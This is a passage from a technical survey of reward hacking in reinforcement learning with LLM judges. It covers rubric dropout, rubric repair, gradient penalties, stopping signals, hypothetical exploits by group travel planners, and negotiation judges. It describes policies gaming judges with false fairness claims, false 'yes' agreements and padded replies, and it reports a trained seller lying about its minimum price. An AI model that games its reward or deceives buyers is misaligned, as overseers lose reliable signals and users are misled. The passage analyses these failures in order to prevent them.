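Exploitability is how quickly a habit spreads once the policy has found it. In five of the six runs, the habit's prevalence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The set format spread more slowly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its being harder to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time, but it produced each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread. This fits the earlier GRPO example, where a smaller bonus gave the same advantages when nothing else separated the plans, though plans in real groups also differ in other ways.

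### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to vary which criteria count toward the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same question lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing at steps where that criterion is removed.

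On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. It only shrinks the average advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so any benefit must come from the noise dropout adds. That noise is greatest for answers that lead because of a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the results on other benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores as percentages, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

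| Policy and benchmark | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, 30% dropout | Late score, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
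| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved the late scores by up to 3.0 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. But every late score with dropout was lower than the peak without it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 18.0 and 16.4 points with it. Keeping the best checkpoint from ordinary training would have worked better than training to the end with dropout, though finding that checkpoint requires a stronger judge or some other signal. The comparison slightly favours the peaks, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance, but chance can't explain a gap of ten points or more.

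Removing too many criteria also lowers scores. On medical questions with the 8-billion-parameter policy, removing 60% of the criteria lowered the late score by 0.5 points. Repeated criteria weaken the method too. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears entirely only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that removes similar criteria as a block, which did better for both subjects and all three model sizes.

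Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair rubrics before training starts. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. In separate calls, the same model checks whether the answer has a serious defect and, if so, revises the rubric to catch it. The system accepts a revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and the model finds that the other criteria still work. It repeats these steps for up to seven rounds.

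The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.09% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for the best existing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were small.

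These results are stronger evidence of better rubrics than of less hacking. Yang and colleagues did not track both a proxy reward and a reference reward during training. Instead, they cite the policies' higher win rates after adjusting for length and style, which they describe as indirect evidence of less hacking. The attacker also searches for answers that the rubric would accept, regardless of how often the policy would write them, so it may use its rounds on flaws that the policy would rarely exploit.

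Gradient regularization leaves the judge unchanged and alters the update. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a penalty from the policy's average reward J:

objective = J − γ‖∇J‖²

The gradient ∇J measures how sharply the average reward responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If true quality changes gradually from one answer to a similar one, a sudden jump in the judge's score is probably an error. The penalty steers the policy away from such jumps.

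In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The true reward collapsed as the gradient grew under ordinary training, but did not collapse with the penalty. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the judge was given the correct answers, which are not available to a judge of group plans. The theory is also limited because it assumes that answers vary continuously, which text does not. Ackermann and colleagues do not show that the penalty keeps a policy away from regions where the judge is wrong by a constant amount.

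Stopping in time may be the most practical option, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for it that needs no stronger judge. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy would find those answers with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

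The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would if it could see it. With the weak judge, the gap moved towards zero until the middle of training, then stalled or reversed while the proxy reward kept rising. The gap's correlation with the reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

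The benefit Mahmoud and colleagues measured in reference reward was modest. For policies of three sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, while stopping at the proxy reward's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap also cannot be used to detect what the rubric leaves out. With the stronger judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the original model's answers.

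A developer can also search the training logs. CHERRL introduces an agent that compares early and late answers to find when a new habit appeared. The agent's best version found the onset in all six runs with hacking, with an average error of 20 steps. Each run had only one planted flaw, so real logs would be harder to read.

### How a group planner could exploit its judge

None of these experiments involved an answer for several people, so the examples that follow are inferences.

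Suppose a rubric for six travellers includes the criterion "meets everyone's dietary needs". One person is vegetarian, another is allergic to nuts and a third eats only halal food. A judge that finds a vegetarian restaurant in the plan might give full credit for the criterion, which is the most common kind of mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' data. The policy would then earn as much for meeting one person's needs as for meeting everyone's, and a plan that suits one person is easier to write. Larger groups add more requirements to the same criterion, which gives the judge more chances to overlook one.

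A strict judge creates a different problem with this criterion, because a plan that feeds five of the six properly gets no more credit than one that feeds nobody. The policy therefore learns nothing about diets until it happens to write a plan that suits all six. Separate criteria for each traveller avoid both problems. A program can then combine the verdicts by any rule the developer chooses, such as counting only the worst-served person. The judge could still match each criterion too loosely, for example by accepting any park as a "quiet spot" even if it is packed on Saturdays.

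A policy could also learn to claim fairness. If a criterion rewards plans that balance the travellers' interests, the judge may give a high score to a plan that says everyone gets an equal share, even when the schedule is unequal. This resembles the self-praise in CHERRL, but a policy might learn it sooner. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, whereas a planner that has considered everyone will often explain its compromises, so claims of fairness may be more common in good plans. Training would then reinforce these claims from the start.

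To prevent this, a program could remove such commentary before the judge estimates how well the plan serves each traveller. The explanation can still help people accept a compromise, so the judge could score it separately for a small part of the reward.

An incomplete rubric could do harm even if the judge made no mistakes. If each of six travellers has four wishes, the rubric has 24 criteria that reward the plan for including something. A policy could satisfy more of them by packing each day with activities, and it would lose nothing for exhausting the group unless another criterion covered that. GroupTravelBench avoids some of this problem by deducting points when a plan includes things people want to avoid or exceeds their daily activity limits.

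Exploits like these are another possible reason, besides fine-tuning and noisy rewards, why the travel planners that Zheng and colleagues trained on ordinary rewards were less fair.

The remedies would need changes for groups. Random dropout could remove all of one traveller's criteria but keep everyone else's, so the policy would face no reward penalty for neglecting her in that step. With four criteria each and 50% dropout, this would happen to a given traveller about 6% of the time. It could happen far more often if a program treated her criteria as one block. Removing the same number of criteria from each traveller's list would prevent it. RubricArmor's attacker could be given a more specific task, such as writing a plan that satisfies every criterion but serves one named traveller badly.

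Gradient regularization is harder to adapt to group plans because their true quality can change abruptly. For example, replacing one restaurant can make a plan dangerous for someone with an allergy. The penalty is also not designed to catch steady errors, such as a judge consistently undervaluing the photographer's wishes.

### Auditing exposure for group plans

A developer could estimate the exposure of such patterns before training. No study covered here has tried this with group plans, but Lyu and colleagues' procedure would need only a few changes to do so.

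1. Define each pattern so that a program can detect it. Hidden preference tables like GroupTravelBench's make this possible. One pattern might be a plan that says it meets everyone's dietary needs but fails at least one person's table.
2. Sample plans from the starting policy and count how often the pattern appears. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers for each starting policy and difficulty level.
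3. Show the judge plans with the pattern and record how often it credits them.
4. Multiply the two rates by the number of plans per training step.
5. Repeat the calculation for easy and hard requests, because the same pattern can gain on one and lose on the other.

For the last step, Lyu and colleagues offer a second score, which estimates whether a pattern will gain or lose in a typical group. If p is the share of answers with the pattern, a is the rate at which the judge accepts it, and q is the rate at which it accepts the policy's answers overall, the score is

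p(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The invented figures below compare two patterns, with 256 plans per step. The judge accepts 15% of all plans for hard requests and 50% for easy ones.

| Pattern | Share of plans | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Score on hard requests | Score on easy requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves some travellers but claims to serve all | 20% | 30% | 15.4 | +0.084 | −0.080 |
| Claims fairness without evidence | 2% | 80% | 4.1 | +0.036 | +0.012 |

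On hard requests, the policy would probably exploit partial service before the claim of fairness, because it already writes partial-service plans ten times as often. An audit of the judge alone would point to the claim of fairness instead, because that claim leads the judge into error far more often. On easy requests, the judge accepts partial-service plans less often than other plans, so training would discourage them and only the claim of fairness would become more common.

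Partial service is probably common without any planting, unlike the worthless answers in the mathematics experiments, because even a planner that is not exploiting the judge will often overlook someone. Group planning may also be closer to the hard problems than the easy ones, since models rarely produced fully valid plans on GroupTravelBench. But exposure depends on how many plans the judge accepts, and a lenient judge could accept most of them.

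Many judges return a score from 1 to 10, so there is no acceptance rate. A developer could instead multiply the pattern's frequency by the average advantage of the plans that have it. To isolate the pattern's effect, a program could edit a good plan so that it fails one traveller but makes the same claims. Suppose the edit lowers her utility from 8 to 3 and she has a third of the weight. The score should fall by about 1.7 points. If it falls by only 0.3, the judge has missed most of the harm. Repeating the test for different travellers would show whose losses the judge is most likely to miss.

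The audit can cover only patterns that someone has thought of, and it describes the policy as it was before training. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the new pattern more readily. In the invented example, the claim of fairness could spread the same way once partial service became common. The developer would therefore have to sample new plans and repeat the audit during training.

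## Judged agreement and measured payoffs in negotiation

The travel judges scored finished plans. In a negotiation, the parties work out the result over many turns, and they may fail to agree. Each may also hide facts that the others need, such as the lowest price it would accept. When the parties record their deal only in conversation, a judge has to read the conversation to decide whether they reached one. If a language model makes that decision during training, its mistakes can determine whether a dialogue earns any reward.

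### Training on agreements that a judge recognizes

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge both to recognize agreements and to score them. Gemini-3-Pro wrote 1,100 training dilemmas, from allocating a hospital's last ventilator to dealing with a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas.

1. The training program picks a dilemma and one of 25 pairs of conflicting personas. In one pair, the first persona always wants the cheapest option and the second wants to invest heavily in a high-end result.
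2. Qwen3-14B plays both personas. Training updates one copy of the model, while the other is a frozen copy of the current version.
3. In each turn, both copies speak once. GPT-4o-mini then reads the latest exchange and rules on whether they have agreed on a single concrete plan.
4. The dialogue ends when the ruling is "yes" or after seven turns. Without a "yes", the reward is zero.
5. After a "yes", the copy in training writes a final answer that describes and justifies the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5.
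6. GRPO compares eight dialogues about the same dilemma and personas. It adjusts the probability of the words in the dialogue, not those in the final answer, because the aim is to teach the model to negotiate and not merely to summarize.

The score measures "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The judge's instructions favour solutions that benefit everyone over compromises in which everyone loses a little. But the judge gives the joint answer one score and doesn't separately score how well it serves each persona.

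During training, the agreement rate on held-out dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues then had GPT-5.2, which had no role in training, compare final answers to 100 new conflicts. The table shows how often it chose the negotiation-trained model's answer when the models generated text with some randomness.

| Compared with | Better conflict resolution | More Collective Agency |
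|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Model trained without negotiation | 72.8% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its verdict changed with the order. Without randomness in the text, the win rate against the original model on conflict resolution was 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three runs, so that result is much less certain.

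The model trained without negotiation learned from open-ended questions, also with a Collective Agency score as its reward. It did better than the original model on that measure but worse on conflict resolution. This suggests that the model trained with negotiation learned something it would not have learned from the score alone. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the dialogue from that of the dilemmas and the opposing personas.

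Using a different judge for evaluation is a sensible precaution, but the two judges' scores for the same 100 negotiated outcomes had a correlation of only 0.24. Randomness doesn't explain this disagreement, because GPT-5.2's scores from two separate runs had a correlation of 0.93.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that the training judge's scores are still directionally correct. Outcomes that GPT-4o-mini scored 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 2.00, 3.22, 3.42 and 3.58 from GPT-5.2. However, the first average comes from just two dialogues, and GRPO compares individual answers, not averages. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that the judges put a random pair of answers in the same order only 58% of the time. The sample mixed different dilemmas, so the judges could agree more or less often within a GRPO group.

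### What a wrong "yes" is worth

The quality score counts only if the judge rules "yes" on agreement. Suppose six of eight dialogues reach real agreements that score 4, one openly fails, and one ends in friendly words without a plan. With correct rulings, the last two each score zero and get an advantage of −1.73. If the judge mistakes the friendly words for a deal and that dialogue's final answer scores 4, its advantage becomes +0.38, so training makes such dialogues more likely.

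The final answer could easily score 4, because the model writes it after the dialogue and can add the plan that the dialogue lacked. The judge that scores the answer may be unable to tell that the plan was added. According to the paper, this judge receives the dialogue, but the published prompt template contains only the dilemma, the personas and the final answer.

Giving zero reward for failure also means that almost any deal gets a higher reward than no deal. On the judge's scale, a score of 1 is for answers that reduce people's agency, for example through coercion or dependency. A deal with that score would still get a higher reward than an honest failure to agree.

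The gate can also favour early concessions. A policy that gives in at once and always scores 4 does better than one that holds out for a 5 but reaches agreement only three times in four, because the second averages 3.75. This pressure was probably weak for most of the dilemmas, since only about 3% of training dialogues failed, but it would be stronger for personas that are hard to reconcile. The pair with the lowest agreement rate, one wanting a perfectly orderly plan and the other an element of chaos, agreed 82.5% of the time. At that rate, holding out for a 5 would average about 4.1, only slightly more than the guaranteed 4.

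The judge's instructions address some of these problems by requiring a "no" if the agents have agreed only on vague principles or postponed the decision, or if one has given in unwillingly. But the judge receives only the latest exchange, so it could miss that a persona dropped its main demand two turns earlier. It could also mistake giving in for agreement if the persona did so cheerfully.

One of the paper's examples shows how a deal can favour one side without appearing to. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which another person is in prison. One persona wants to honour confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model suggests encouraging the client to confess to the authorities, which it claims "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client could refuse, and then the therapist would keep the secret and the prisoner would stay in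 prison. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, partly on the grounds that the original overpromised exoneration, although both answers promised it.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not report how accurate the judge's agreement rulings were, which persona conceded more, or what people thought of the results. They point out that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and they suggest measuring how well solutions satisfy both agents. The higher agreement rate and shorter dialogues don't show whether the solutions did so, because both measures depend on the judge's rulings. Both would also have improved if the policy had learned to trigger a false "yes" sooner.

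Developers could check the gate by having people label a sample of the dialogues that passed. They could also ask each agent separately to write down the terms it accepted, and withhold the reward if the two versions differ. Neither check would show whether the terms are fair, so they would still need to score each side's utility separately.

### When a program can compute the payoff

In some negotiations, a program can replace the LLM judge in deciding whether the two sides agreed and how much each gained. A sale happens when one side formally accepts the other's price. If the seller's cost and the buyer's budget are known, the program can calculate the seller's gain, or surplus, as the price minus the cost, and the buyer's as the budget minus the price.

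Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a different team from the one that studied facilitators, trained a seller on this kind of reward. The seller has one item and bargains with three simulated buyers in separate conversations. It has too few messages to bargain fully with everyone, so it has to find out who can pay most. The reward is

- min{1, (price − cost) / (list price − cost)} for a sale at or above cost
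- 0 for no sale
- −1 for offering or accepting a price below cost, or for breaking certain other rules, such as the message format

Walking away is therefore better than selling at a loss. In the dilemma training, walking away is never better, because every agreement earns at least as much as failing to agree.

One item is a baby-stroller accessory with a list price of $34.99. The seller's cost, which acts as its reserve price, is $18.75, and one buyer has a budget of $38.37. The table shows three possible sales to that buyer.

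| Price | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Total surplus | Seller's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $1.25 | $18.37 | $19.62 | 0.08 |
| $28.56 | $9.81 | $9.81 | $19.62 | 0.60 |
| $34.99 | $16.24 | $3.38 | $19.62 | 1.00 |

The price only divides the total surplus between the buyer and the seller. A reward for fair deals could use the lower of the two surpluses or the Nash product, and both are highest at $28.56. The reward in this experiment counts only the seller's surplus.

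Choosing the right buyer does create value. The second buyer's budget is $25.83, so that sale would produce a total surplus of only $7.08. The third buyer's budget is $17.64, which is less than the item cost the seller, so no price would suit both sides.

The seller, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was trained for 72 steps. At first, it broke its own price floor in about a quarter of negotiations, but this nearly stopped within 12 steps. Between steps 12 and 30, its deal rate rose from 46% to 62%, but it sold mostly near cost and talked to fewer buyers. It learned to look for the best buyer and hold out for higher prices only after that. By the end of training, about 97% of its sales went to the buyer with the largest budget, and it captured about 68% of the gap between cost and list price.

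The middle phase shows that training on a measured payoff can also make a model settle too readily for a while. But the reward was still higher for good deals than for thin ones, so the seller had an incentive to improve. According to Liu and colleagues, the trained seller earned more than two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on products it had not seen in training.

*Learning to Sell* (2026) extends the approach to a seller with several products. Its 30-billion-parameter seller matched or beat the general-purpose models it was compared with, including some with more than a trillion parameters. The general-purpose models could favour early agreements and many sales over the seller's total surplus. If negotiating models already tend to settle early, a reward for reaching any agreement could reinforce this.

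### What the payoff leaves out

The stroller transcript also shows that a profit-based reward can teach a seller to make false claims. The trained seller tells one buyer that it "cannot accept less than list price" and another that it cannot go below $34.99. Both statements are false, since any price above $18.75 would be profitable. Liu and colleagues describe the tactic as price anchoring, and many people would consider it ordinary haggling. But the seller would get the same reward for reaching a given price by lying as by describing the product accurately, so the reward does not discourage lying. One transcript cannot show how often the trained seller lies.

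The measured payoff also doesn't penalize pressure or damaged relationships. Each negotiation ends with the sale, so a buyer who feels cheated has no chance to refuse future deals or warn others. A developer could add penalties for particular statements, such as a false claim about a minimum price, because the program knows the seller's cost. Writing a rule for a misleading hint or a bullying tone would be much harder.

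Even when the reward is a computed payoff, a language model still plays the other side during training, so a policy could learn phrases that work on that model but not on people. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer against a simulated seller that can't go below its cost. The buyer may still find arguments that persuade a model to give up more of its profit than a person would. Liu and colleagues report that their seller coped well with unfamiliar bargaining styles and budgets, which is some evidence that it didn't rely on narrow tricks, but only in simulated markets.

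A seller can check its own profit without knowing the buyer's budget, but a program scoring the Fuzhou trip or the committee's budget would need every party's private values.

### How well judges assess social behaviour

An LLM judge could score honesty and courtesy alongside the payoff if it can recognize them. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 152 pairs of replies to social situations, such as a strained conversation between two former colleagues. For each pair, a judge had to say which reply was better, or that both were good or both were poor. Three human experts set the correct answers.

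| Evaluator | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One independent human annotator per item | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% |

With 152 items, each judge's figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test cannot rank the four models. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance.

These figures may understate how useful the judges would be in training. When people prefer the first reply, a judge that calls both poor does less harm under GRPO than one that prefers the second, but Wang and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of error. However, the judges' written reasons matched the experts' even less often than their labels did, between 16% and 25% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The test also covers only single replies, while a negotiation judge has to follow concessions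 over many turns.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) used such a judge to supply the reward when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line in everyday conversations between two people. Their judge had an advantage over a negotiation judge because it could compare each prediction with what the person had really said.

Before training, Gandhi and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 50 examples. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34 for intent and 0.35 for style, but above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, so the reward used only the last two qualities. To reduce costs, they used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the training judge. Its scores on these two qualities had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's. This is weak evidence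 that Qwen's scores agree with people's, because if Claude's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with both, the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies became less humanlike. The scores reached about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before replying. Two annotators compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations. The original model's replies won 36.5% of the time, and replies from the models trained on the judge's scores never won. A model trained directly to make the real replies more probable won 47.25% of the time.

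The policies had learned to write long replies full of needless reassurance, to repeat earlier lines, and to put several alternative replies in parentheses. Penalizing length led to other tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a better judge would probably have helped. The study involved no bargaining, but in a negotiation the equivalent of offering several replies might be an agreement that lists both sides' preferred terms without choosing between them.

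### One failed sale, two judgments

Sotopia, which simulates encounters between two characters with private goals, is closer to negotiation. Sotopia-RL, a 2025 method, trained agents on it using rewards for several social qualities. Sun and colleagues later used Sotopia in the experiment where ordinary GRPO raised the overall score but made the characters worse at keeping secrets.

In the paper's own method, DITTO, the judge writes an explanation of what went wrong after each conversation. The policy uses it to try again, and GRPO trains the policy on both attempts. DITTO scored 0.470, compared with 0.423 for ordinary GRPO and 0.300 for GPT-5.4. It also kept secrets better than ordinary GRPO. But GPT-5-nano judged both the training and the final test, so part of DITTO's lead may come from fitting that judge's scoring.

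Sun and colleagues reproduce the judge's feedback on two conversations about the same proposed sale, one from early in training and one from late. The seller needs at least $17.30, and in the early conversation the buyer offers $14 and then $16. Neither conversation ends in a sale, so the seller's profit is zero both times. But the judge gives the early conversation a financial score of 0, treating the missed sale as neutral, and the late one a score of −2, treating it as a loss.

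The judge's score for achieving the seller's goal rose from 1 to 3 because the later conversation came closer to a deal. Such partial credit can help training when every attempt in a GRPO group fails, because the judge can still give the more promising ones higher scores. But if the buyer could never pay more than $16, no price would have suited both sides, and the seller was right to walk away. The judge still criticized the seller for not finding a way to close the deal.

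### Better conversation, no fairer deal

In *MIND*, Do, Yoon and Jung (2026) had two to four simulated travellers negotiate over their conflicting preferences for a group trip, and measured the quality of the negotiation separately from the quality of its result.

Do and colleagues gave each preference a strength from 1 to 10, which only the traveller who held it knew. With their method, travellers spoke more warmly or more firmly depending on how much they cared, guessed from tone how much the others cared, and then decided whether to push, compromise or yield. In the baseline, travellers debated without these steps.

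GPT-4.1 judged the conversations, and a program computed the results from the preferences across 201 negotiations.

| Measure | Baseline | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's preference for fluency | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| Judge's preference for rationality | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| Preferences that survived in the agreement | 25.80% | 23.87% |
| Total satisfaction, weighted by strength | 18.03 | 19.96 |
| Fairness index | 0.6849 | 0.6838 |

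(The baseline's shares in the first two rows assume that the judge declared no ties.)

The fairness index is 1 when everyone has the same weighted satisfaction, and it falls as satisfaction becomes more concentrated. For two travellers with 8 and 2 points, it is (8 + 2)² / (2 × (8² + 2²)), or about 0.74. The index barely changed, even though the judge clearly preferred the new conversations. Do and colleagues still call the consensus "equitable" in their conference abstract.

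The deals met fewer of the travellers' preferences, but total satisfaction rose by about 11% because travellers gave up minor wishes to protect important ones. Whether that makes the deals better depends on how much each wish should count, which a fluency score doesn't measure. The method also gives travellers a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

Do and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores. If a developer used the judge's preference for fluent, rational conversation as a reward, a policy could get a higher reward by improving how the travellers talk, while the same travellers kept getting worse outcomes than the others.
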